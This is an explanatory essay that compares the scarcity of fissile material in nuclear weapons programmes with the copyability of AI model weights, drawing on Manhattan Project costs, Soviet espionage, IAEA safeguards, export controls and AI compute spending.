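# Fissile material and copyable model weights: what is scarce in building decisive weapons and decisive AI

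## What is scarce in building a bomb, and what is scarce in building an AI model?

Making a nuclear weapon or a frontier AI model (one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time) involves one very expensive stage. For the bomb, that stage is producing fissile material, which can sustain the fast chain reaction of a bomb and is in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. For AI, it is training, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to produce a file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it, whereas nobody can duplicate fissile material, and a government can weigh it, count it and lock it up.

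Comparisons between nuclear weapons and AI are common but disputed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes one of the most direct comparisons, proposing that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium.

### From ore to weapon

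Natural uranium is nearly useless for a bomb because only about 0.7% of it is U-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. A bomb-maker has two ways around this. One is to raise the share of U-235 in an enrichment plant, which is slow and expensive because the isotopes are chemically almost identical. Uranium with at least 20% U-235 counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons usually use about 90%. The other is to use a reactor, which turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium from the spent fuel in a chemical plant. With either material, the bomb-maker still has to design the weapon, shape the metal and assemble the device.

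The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, spent most of its money on producing fissile material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the programme's total cost up to the end of 1945 at about $1.89 billion, in the dollars of the time. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, cost $1.19 billion, and Hanford, the site that produced plutonium, cost $390 million. Together they made up 84% of the total. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed and assembled the bombs, cost $74 million, or about 4%.

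These shares include some duplication, because the Manhattan Project built two giant plants at Oak Ridge that worked on different principles, at roughly half a billion dollars each. A later programme that already knew which method worked could have built only one. But even without the more expensive plant, the two material-producing sites cost some fourteen times as much as Los Alamos. By August 1945 the project had produced four devices, one of which it never used.

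### From chips to a running model

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns an input (a question, say) into an output (the next word of an answer). The *weights* are the numbers the network multiplies by. Hardly any of them means anything alone, and the model's abilities depend on all of them together.

*Training* sets the weights. At the start they are random and the output is gibberish. The training program has the network predict what comes next in a stretch of text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. In later rounds the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, or on problems where a program can check the result. When training ends, the developer saves the weights, which together with the code to run them are the finished model.

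*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to this process: data, algorithms (the methods and code that determine what happens to the data) and *compute*, or computing power. It also lists the skilled people who put them together. Compute can be measured in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the paper uses an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100, a leading Nvidia chip of that period, performs a little under 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak and perhaps 30% of that in practice. At the lower rate, a single chip would have needed around 2,100 years to train GPT-4, so developers use thousands at once.

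The counterpart of uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge is the final training run together with all the trial and error that comes before it, because the final run alone accounts for a minority of the spending on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went on the final runs that produced its released models. The rest went on experiments, on generating artificial training data and on models that OpenAI never released. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took 22.6% and 12.3%. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but the final runs' share is well below half at all three.

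*Inference* is running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to turn inputs into answers. A single copy needs far fewer chips than training did (perhaps a few dozen, on the 2024 estimate of Sastry and colleagues), but a company with hundreds of millions of users has to run very many copies, so inference is cheap only on a small scale. OpenAI's inference bill for 2024 was $1.8 billion, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025.

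Most users of the best-known models send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back, without having access to the weights. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own chips, alter it with further training, and pass it on.

The table sets the two chains side by side.

| Bomb | Costly? | AI model | Costly? |
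|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore | A small part of the cost | Advanced chips | Yes, though many developers rent them, so the expense appears as the cost of training and inference |
| Enrichment plant, or reactor and chemical extraction | **Yes, the main cost:** about 84% of Manhattan Project spending | Training, including experiments | **Yes, the main cost of getting a model:** about $5 billion in compute at OpenAI in 2024 |
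| Fissile material | Every further kilogram costs money and time again | Weights | A further copy costs next to nothing |
| Weapon | Small by comparison: about 4% at Los Alamos | Inference | Small for one answer, very large for a mass service |

The rows do not match perfectly. Sastry and colleagues draw much the same parallel in an appendix, but point out that a chip processes the input, which is data, rather than being the input itself. They compare a chip to a centrifuge (the spinning machine that enriches uranium in modern plants) and a data centre to the enrichment plant. The bottom row is also a loose match, because a weapon destroys its fissile material when it explodes, while answering questions leaves a model's weights unchanged.

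### Rival and excludable goods

Economists use two terms, *rival* and *excludable*, to describe how a kilogram of fissile material differs from a file of model weights. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a surgeon's time or irrigation water (Jones, *Paul Romer*, 2019). The Pythagorean theorem is non-rival because any number of people can use it at once without using it up. A good is excludable if others can be kept from using it. An encrypted television broadcast is both non-rival and excludable, since one more viewer takes nothing from the rest, but the broadcaster can shut out anyone who has not paid.

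A kilogram of plutonium is rival, because it can be in only one warhead at a time, and excludable, because its owner can keep others from using it by locking it in a guarded vault.

A chip is also both rival and excludable, but using it does not use it up. It can do only so many operations per second, so the capacity one user takes is unavailable to others. When that user is finished, the owner can rent the chip to the next customer. Such renting is common. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI notes, and rent it from cloud companies. A rented chip is still excludable, because whoever physically possesses it can cut the user off.

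The weights file is non-rival. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so the owner loses no use of the model and may not notice the theft. The file is excludable only while its holder keeps it secret. Sastry and colleagues rate the excludability of a trained model as "medium", against "high" for compute. That seems a fair average of two different situations, since a developer can refuse anyone access to weights it guards but no longer can once it has published them. Klyman and Piliero (2024) write in *AI and the A-bomb* that there is very little anyone can do to stop a model spreading after its open release. Thomas Jefferson made a similar observation about ideas in an 1813 letter quoted in IPPT's *Public goods*. One person can keep an idea private, he wrote, but "the moment it is divulged, it forces itself into the possession of every one".

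Romer's own use of the distinction was mathematical, and the notation helps here. In the version that Jones gives, output *Y* depends on a stock of ideas *A* and a bundle of rival inputs *X*, such as materials, machines and labour:

*Y* = *F*(*A*, *X*), with *F*(*A*, λ*X*) = λ*Y*

The second expression means that doubling the rival inputs (λ = 2) doubles the output, even if the ideas stay the same. A second factory needs new machines and workers, but it can use the same blueprint.

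In a bomb programme, the weapon design belongs in *A* and the fissile material in *X*. A second bomb can reuse the design, but it needs its own uranium or plutonium. With a trained model, the weights belong in *A* and the chips that run them in *X*. Twice as many chips will do about twice as much work without the model being retrained.

Both chains therefore contain something that can be copied and something that is hard to copy. A bomb's design can be copied, but it was the cheaper part, and Sastry and colleagues cite historical research in which access to design information was frequently not enough to produce a weapon. In AI, the model weights can be copied, and they are the product of the most expensive stage. The chips are hard to copy, and a developer needs them both to train the model and to run it.

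### Decisive capability and polarity

In the study of international politics, a *decisive capability* is one large enough to let its holder prevail over rivals who lack it. The atomic bomb is the usual example, though an imperfect one. The United States was the only country that had the bomb from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, yet in those years it could not get the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance. A capability that would be overwhelming in war can still give its holder little diplomatic influence in peacetime. A handful of bombs is also less decisive than a large arsenal with the aircraft or missiles to deliver it. A decisive AI capability is so far only a possibility, and people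 disagree about how likely it is.

*Polarity* is the number of actors with enough power to shape the international order:

- In a unipolar order there is one. The United States in the decade after the Soviet collapse of 1991 is the standard case.
- In a bipolar order there are two, as with the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.
- In a multipolar order there are several. Before 1914 Europe had Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia.

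On most accounts, the world remained bipolar even after Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, so polarity does not depend simply on how many countries have the weapon. Klyman and Piliero write that the two superpowers had an "absolute monopoly" over nuclear weapons. This is strictly true only of the three years before the British test, but it partly captures which countries mattered. They see a weaker form of the same pattern in AI, where by their 2024 figure the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's compute.

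States built the bomb, but private firms build most AI models. Klyman and Piliero cite a count for 2023 in which companies produced 51 notable models and governments produced two. It is unclear whether a company could ever be a pole in its own right or would only add to the power of the state where it is based.

A state that wanted nuclear weapons had to produce fissile material, which was the costly step, or find a supplier willing to part with some, leaving the supplier with less. An actor that wants a frontier AI model can carry out the costly step of training one or obtain a copy of an existing model, leaving the original owner with everything it had before. How does this difference affect the spread of power?

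## Why did fissile material decide who could build a bomb?

By 1941 physicists in several countries understood how an atomic bomb might work. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, had calculated in 1940 that it would need kilograms of enriched uranium, not tonnes. In Leningrad, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton started from a paper Peierls had published and arrived at 10 kg. The historian David Holloway describes both calculations in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). By his count, four countries made a decision about the bomb during the war. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union chose to pursue it, and Germany chose not to. Only the United States had bombs by 1945, because no other country had built the plants to make the fissile material.

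### How much material a bomb needs

When a neutron splits a nucleus of U-235 or plutonium, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, most of these neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. The critical mass is the smallest amount that sustains the reaction. It depends on the lump's shape and density and on what surrounds it, so it varies between bomb designs.

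The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses round figures called significant quantities: 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU), or 8 kg of plutonium. These are the approximate amounts at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", allowing for losses in processing. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading them as the least a bomb can contain. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the bomb-maker, uses 4 kg for plutonium. The IAEA uses its figures to decide how often to inspect, so adopting the US figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, which Moore thinks an underfunded agency would struggle to do.

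### Separating U-235 from U-238

The two isotopes are chemically alike because their atoms have the same 92 electrons. Enrichment plants separate them using their difference in mass, which is a little over 1%. Most plants first turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Fluorine has only one natural isotope, so any difference in mass between two molecules comes from the uranium. The six fluorine atoms add the same mass to every molecule, which reduces the relative difference to less than 1%. A molecule with U-235 has a mass of 349 units and one with U-238 has a mass of 352.

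In *gaseous diffusion*, pumps force the gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes. The lighter molecules move about 0.43% faster on average, so they get through slightly more often. One pass multiplies the ratio of U-235 to U-238 by at most 1.0043. Enriching natural uranium to 90% U-235 means multiplying that ratio by about 1,260, which takes more than 1,600 stages in a row even if every barrier works perfectly. Compressing the gas again at each stage uses a great deal of electricity. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) cites records that put the consumption of Oak Ridge, home of the first large diffusion plant, at about 0.9% of US electricity generation.

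A *gas centrifuge* is a cylinder that spins very fast in a vacuum. The rotation presses the heavier molecules towards the wall and leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in U-235. A slow circulation up and down the cylinder multiplies the effect, so a centrifuge separates far more in one stage than a diffusion barrier does and uses much less energy. But each machine processes very little gas, so a plant needs hundreds or thousands of them. The American physicist Jesse Beams separated chlorine isotopes this way in 1934, but a team led by captive German and Austrian engineers developed the design behind modern plants in the Soviet Union after the war.

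### Measuring the effort: separative work

Engineers measure enrichment in *separative work units* (SWU). Suppose a plant takes in *F* kilograms of uranium with a U-235 share of *f*. It turns out *P* kilograms of product with a share of *p* and leaves *T* kilograms of waste, or tails, with a share of *t*. The separative work is

*W* = *P*·*V*(*p*) + *T*·*V*(*t*) − *F*·*V*(*f*), with *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1)·ln(*x*/(1 − *x*))

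*V* is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. Its formula is chosen so that a given machine does the same amount of separative work per hour on natural uranium as on nearly finished product. A single stage shifts the concentration by an amount proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), which is very small when one isotope is rare. The second derivative of *V* is 1/(*x*²(1 − *x*)²), which cancels that effect exactly. A plant's capacity is therefore the sum of its machines' capacities.

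Take 1 kg of uranium at 90%, made from natural uranium (0.711%) with tails of 0.3%. The amounts of U-235 going in and coming out have to match, which gives

*F* = (0.9 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218.2 kg, and *T* ≈ 217.2 kg

The values of *V* are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so

*W* ≈ 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU

One significant quantity of U-235 is 25 kg, the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Producing that much enriched uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units and 6.1 tonnes of natural uranium.

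Most of that work comes early. Putting the same 25 kg of U-235 into uranium at 4%, roughly the level of power-station fuel, takes about 3,300 SWU, and reaching 20% takes about 4,800 in total. By then the plant has removed the great majority of the U-238 and has much less material left to process. At the August 2025 spot price of $188 per SWU, the whole job would have cost only about $1 million, but commercial enrichers sell to power companies and would not knowingly supply a weapons programme. A state that wants HEU for a bomb therefore generally has to build and run its own plant.

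### Making plutonium

The other route is to make plutonium in a reactor, which avoids separating isotopes. Some nuclei of U-238 absorb a neutron and become U-239, which decays within hours into neptunium and then over several days into plutonium-239. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces, so a 100-megawatt reactor would take about three months to make 8 kg.

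The operators then have to extract the plutonium from the spent fuel, a step called *reprocessing*. They dissolve the fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium with solvents or other chemicals. This works because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but the fuel is so radioactive that the staff must do everything by remote control, behind thick concrete. The reactor is also hard to build. An early design needed tens of tonnes of uranium and hundreds of tonnes of graphite, both extremely pure, because traces of some other elements absorb neutrons.

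Plutonium also makes the weapon harder to design. The simplest bomb, the gun type, fires one piece of HEU into another. Reactor-made plutonium contains some plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, these neutrons would set off the chain reaction too early, and the bomb would fizzle. A plutonium bomb therefore works by *implosion*, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it within microseconds.

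### Where the money went

The Manhattan Project took both routes and spent far more on them than on Los Alamos. K-25, the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, alone cost nearly seven times as much as the laboratory. Even special operating materials, chiefly uranium but also graphite and fluorine, cost more than the laboratory, at $103 million in Brookings's table.

Wellerstein also separates spending on plant from spending on operations. Plant, which he takes to mean construction and other one-off costs, made up about 73% of the total and 87% at Hanford. The money bought a system for producing bombs, and the few bombs of 1945 were its first output. He thinks Germany failed because it never built such a system. German physicists were not very far behind in their understanding, but Germany never got from laboratory work to industrial production. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told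 Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

Designing the bomb was hard, even though its budget was small. Implosion was difficult enough that Los Alamos used some of its scarce plutonium on a full test in July 1945. But even a laboratory with a perfect design could not have built an implosion bomb to test without plutonium.

### The attempt to buy up the world's uranium

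General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army, hoped to stop other countries from building a bomb by controlling the supply of ore. In June 1944 the American and British governments founded the Combined Development Trust, chaired by Groves, to buy up uranium and thorium, a metal that a reactor can turn into another fissile isotope. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Groves's staff had compiled intelligence on ore in more than fifty countries, and the Trust's money went through his personal bank account to hide it from Congress.

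The Trust's most important source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, whose output Belgium promised it in 1945. The Congo supplied 68% of the roughly 9,100 tonnes of uranium that the Manhattan Project acquired before it closed at the start of 1947, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*. The Trust also operated in Portugal, Brazil and India. Groves said its policy was to seek exclusive control of all deposits, wherever they were, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*. Not every government agreed. When an American diplomat sounded out Sweden's foreign minister in 1945, both men were wary of discussing Russia directly. In his report, held in the State Department's files, the diplomat attributed the minister's reluctance to politics.

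Groves knew that the monopoly was incomplete. His letter of 3 December 1945 to the US Secretary of War, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945), put the Trust countries' share of output at 97%, counting only countries already mining uranium. They held only 35% of the large low-grade deposits that might be mined regardless of cost, and the rest were in Russia and Argentina. Groves wrote that complete control was impossible, but he still expected to keep the lead because Russia's ore would probably stay in the ground "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

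In January 1946 Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) reports that in April 1945 the Soviet uranium mines had only 565 workers, and that ore came down from the Pamir mountains on donkeys and occasionally camels. As late as August 1945, Holloway says, the Soviet leadership did not know where the project would get its uranium. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951 some 200,000 people were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, chiefly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 others were prospecting or mining in the Soviet Union.

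The Trust failed because uranium is a fairly common element. Few people had looked for it before 1945, so known deposits were a poor guide to what a determined search would find. The Soviet army also occupied some of the best uranium deposits in Europe. The temporary scarcity probably did delay the Soviet project. A state with ore still needed reactors and plants to turn it into bomb material.

### What the spies gave the Soviet Union

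The Soviet Union is the best test of how much fissile material mattered, because it obtained the design of a working bomb without having the material. In October 1941 John Cairncross, one of the Soviet spies known as the Cambridge Five, passed on a secret British study that judged a bomb feasible. Nobody in Moscow acted on it, because the German army was advancing on the city and Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a research project only in September 1942. When Kurchatov read the British study that autumn, he concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought.

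The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked under Peierls and had begun passing on secrets after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. He went to Los Alamos in 1944. Holloway singles out two things he passed on from there, the problem of spontaneous fission in plutonium and a detailed description of the implosion bomb that the United States tested in July 1945 and dropped on Nagasaki. The fission problem was news to Soviet physicists because they had no plutonium samples to measure.

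Other people at Los Alamos were spying too. Theodore Hall was 19 when he gave the Soviet Union information on implosion. Historians did not identify a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, until 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). A Soviet physicist who joined the secret police's atomic section after the war found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, mostly American. *Notes on Dark Sun*, reading notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a list of the reports' subjects, which includes several types of reactor and the machinery for gaseous diffusion as well as the bomb itself.

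Estimates of how much time the spies saved are rough. Holloway's is "months or even years", according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). A popular account, MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, gives one to two years and attributes the figure to unnamed historians. Any figure is a judgement, because nobody can rerun the project without the spies.

The question is also sensitive in Russia. After 1991 some Russian publications presented the KGB's spies as the true fathers of the Soviet bomb. Shamberg calls this a distortion and points to the strength of Soviet nuclear physics before the war. Holloway largely agrees that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb unaided, though more slowly. Secrecy made the argument worse, because Kurchatov could not tell his staff where his information came from, and many of them attributed it to his intuition or to another Soviet team. Some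 learned decades later that he already had the results they had worked hard to get.

### What set the date of the 1949 test

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The test shocked US officials because, according to MiGFlug, the CIA had given mid-1953 as the most probable date only weeks earlier. But the bomb was two years behind the Soviets' own schedule. Kurchatov had first promised it for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the project could not meet that date.

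The Soviet Union took far longer to get the material for its first bomb than to get a design. It had had a description of the American bomb since 1945, so the design can hardly have caused the delay. Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American bomb because they were under pressure to be quick. Kurchatov's first experimental reactor needed about 50 tonnes of very pure uranium, but the first ingot Soviet metallurgists produced, in December 1944, weighed little more than 1 kg. In 1945 a search party that included Khariton solved the problem by finding about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in defeated Germany. According to Khariton, Kurchatov reckoned that the find saved a year. American troops had meanwhile carried off ten times as much from an area about to pass to the Soviet army.

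The Soviet experimental reactor started up in December 1946. The first reactor able to make plutonium in quantity followed only in mid-1948, according to Wikipedia's *Soviet atomic bomb project*, and soon broke down. Holloway said in an interview that it was shut down for a year. That can hardly be exact, since the reactor started only about fourteen months before the bomb test and had to produce the bomb's plutonium in that time. Even a much shorter shutdown would have used up a good part of those months.

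Enrichment went even worse, and the project had no HEU until 1951. Holloway says that if HEU had been available earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type uranium weapon. The Soviet Union tested the more difficult design first because it had plutonium but no HEU.

The spies may still have saved time. Some of what they stole dealt with reactors and diffusion plants, the slowest part of the work. The design information may have mattered as well. Without Fuchs, Soviet physicists would probably have discovered the problem with plutonium only when their own reactor began to produce it, in 1948 or 1949. Even with far more people and money than most laboratories, Los Alamos needed about a year to get from that discovery to a working implosion bomb. A delay of a year or two is therefore plausible, though this is an inference and is not recorded in the archives.

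No document could replace the mining, building and irradiation needed to make fissile material. The Manhattan Project, which could buy ore that had already been mined, involved about 130,000 people by Wellerstein's figure. The Soviet project, which had the stolen reports, involved more than 600,000 in 1951, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

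## How far did controls on nuclear material limit the spread of the bomb?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six uranium bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union. Sweden, Switzerland, Brazil, Argentina, South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq and Libya all worked on a bomb or the means to make one, then stopped. Around thirty governments at least explored building a bomb, according to the broadest published counts.

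Officials in the early 1960s feared that the bomb would spread further than it did. President Kennedy said in March 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have it in the 1970s. According to the Wilson Center, an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission had warned three years earlier that the gas centrifuge could put U-235 within reach of 20 to 30 foreign countries. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that several founders of the nuclear order thought they could not stop the spread at all. In the mid-1970s, six or seven countries had the bomb, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device but had no arsenal.

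Controls don't deserve credit for the whole difference between these warnings and what happened. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and described only a possibility. The 1960 warning counted countries that could master the technique, whether or not they wanted a bomb.

### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the five states that tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons. All other members must let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material under a system called safeguards. In mid-2025, 191 states had a safeguards agreement in force (IAEA, 2025).

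It starts with a declaration. The state lists its nuclear material and hands over the design of every plant that handles it, and inspectors visit to check that the building matches the drawings. The operator then divides the plant into *material balance areas* and records what enters and leaves each one. Periodically the operator measures everything in the area and compares the result with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for:

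*MUF* = (*B* + *I* − *O*) − *E*

Here *B* is the stock at the start, *I* what came in, *O* what went out and *E* the stock at the end. The result should be zero at a power station, where the material sits in numbered fuel assemblies. It rarely is in a plant that handles powders or liquids, because some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error. Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The error could be up to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities (the IAEA's 8 kg threshold for a possible bomb). Annual accounting could not distinguish a diversion of that size from measurement error, so inspectors at such plants draw up balances much more often and monitor the process itself.

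Seals and cameras help inspectors monitor nuclear material between visits. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a container, and a camera records who moved what. The IAEA counted 25,600 seals and 1,414 cameras in one year of the pandemic.

Most inspections are routine and go to agreed points in declared plants, sometimes at short notice. Inspectors audit the records, measure the material and wipe surfaces for stray particles, which can reveal undeclared enrichment. They visit more often when a state could turn the material into a bomb more quickly. The IAEA's goal is to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium and unused highly enriched uranium, three months for such material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. It can also ask for a special inspection if a state's explanations do not satisfy it. When it asked North Korea for one in 1993, the government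 refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Nuclear safeguards are good at detecting when material goes missing from a declared plant, but they were much worse at finding undeclared ones. In the 1980s they mostly missed a large secret enrichment programme in Iraq (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*). The programme came to light in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War.

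In response, the IAEA wrote the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplementary agreement. It requires a state to report on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, including research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. According to the IAEA, inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting, and can take environmental samples elsewhere. By mid-2025, 144 states had a protocol in force. Where both agreements apply, the agency can draw a "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. For 2025 it drew that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

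All of this depends on inspectors having access. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors left the country in June 2025 after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% on the day the attacks began. That contains enough U-235 for about ten significant quantities, and by the formula for separative work, Iran had already done about 97% of the enrichment needed to make it weapons-grade. The agency had verified all but 8 kg of it. A year later, the agency could not report the stockpile's size or whereabouts, and it did not know the exact location of one enrichment plant that Iran had declared. In November 2026 it still could not rule out a diversion, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of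 nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

### Controls on exports

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries began to meet in London the next year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The group keeps two lists. One covers equipment made specially for nuclear work, which members export only under safeguards. The other, added in 1992 after the discoveries in Iraq, covers dual-use goods such as high-strength steel, precision machine tools and certain vacuum pumps. Each member government enforces the lists through its own export licences and tells the others when it refuses a sale.

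A refused export licence can reveal that a state is trying to buy parts for a centrifuge plant long before there is a plant to inspect. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group has no inspectors of its own, and it learns little about parts that a state makes at home, buys just below the listed specification, or orders through a non-member country. Its guidelines are not a treaty, and in 2008 its members exempted India, which has never joined the NPT. Röhrlich observes that, across the whole regime, states adopted the instruments they were willing to agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

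### The Khan network

The modern centrifuge had spread to other countries before anyone stole it. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner who helped develop it in the Soviet Union, went free in 1956, and American officials persuaded him to repeat his work at the University of Virginia. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* traces the later American and European machines to that work. The European ones belonged to Urenco, a consortium of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands.

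Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco. His employer gave him centrifuge documents to translate and sent him to the plant at Almelo. At the end of 1975 he went home with designs for working centrifuges and the names of the firms that made the parts. Pakistan used the names to buy dual-use equipment for a secret plant at Kahuta. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the United States and its allies made only a half-hearted effort to stop this, because Cold War priorities came first. Even with these advantages, Pakistan did not have weapons-grade uranium until the early 1980s.

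Khan then became a supplier himself. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered a complete plant with about 10,000 centrifuges and received a weapon design. The components came from workshops in several countries, including Malaysia, which was outside the Suppliers Group, and middlemen shipped them through Dubai. American and British intelligence services had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

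Export licensing therefore failed to stop the network for about fifteen years, until intelligence work ended it. Libya, the network's best-supplied customer, never had a working enrichment plant.

### Could most states build centrifuges anyway?

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, thinks that supply controls get too much credit for the small number of nuclear powers. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or goods that exporters could control. The centrifuge was once hard to make, but ordinary manufacturing is now more than precise enough. A small centrifuge plant is also hard to find. Kemp's evidence includes the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries, and more than a dozen developed the technology independently,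 according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

One of Kemp's examples is an American experiment in the early 1960s. The Union Carbide Nuclear Company put no more than 15 people on the problem, and within 15 months they had built and run a group of linked centrifuges. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp as saying that a plant for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. He put its cost at as little as $20 million.

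Union Carbide's own forecasts were less encouraging for a country seeking a bomb. In 1960 the company thought an industrial country would need about five years to produce HEU, and a country with little industry about eight years with outside help. In 1964, after its engineers had built the machines, it raised its estimate for an industrial country to eight years and judged that the least industrial countries could not develop centrifuges alone. It also estimated that knowledge of American techniques would save two or three years. These estimates are old, and Kemp's point is that manufacturing has improved since then.

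A stronger objection is that Italy and Sweden built centrifuges alone, but neither went on to make a bomb. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea worried other governments most, and *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a summary of a conference talk, concludes that all four depended on illicit foreign purchases because none could make the machines unaided.

Blocking a purchase of parts delays a state even if, as Kemp could argue, the state was able to make them and chose to buy because it was quicker. Delay is most of what defenders of export controls say the controls achieve. Foreign purchases also leave traces, as Libya's did. Kemp accepts that technical barriers can make things worse for a state that runs research badly, and he names Libya and possibly Iraq. Even a few such cases are a large share of the states that have seriously wanted a bomb since the 1970s.

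### Why most states held back

Controls cannot explain why some states that already know how to make fissile material have not built weapons. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten such states, all technologically advanced NPT members that understand the complete fuel cycle.

American protection gave several countries a reason not to build the bomb. Japan and West Germany could rely on the United States to deter an attack, and the United States could also put pressure on allies that depended on its protection. South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s but cancelled in 1976, after Washington made clear that the alliance was at stake. Taiwan ended its programme in 1988, when a senior scientist who had been informing the CIA defected and the United States demanded that the programme close. Protection is not a complete explanation, since Britain and France built bombs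 as members of NATO, and Sweden gave up its programme without being in any alliance.

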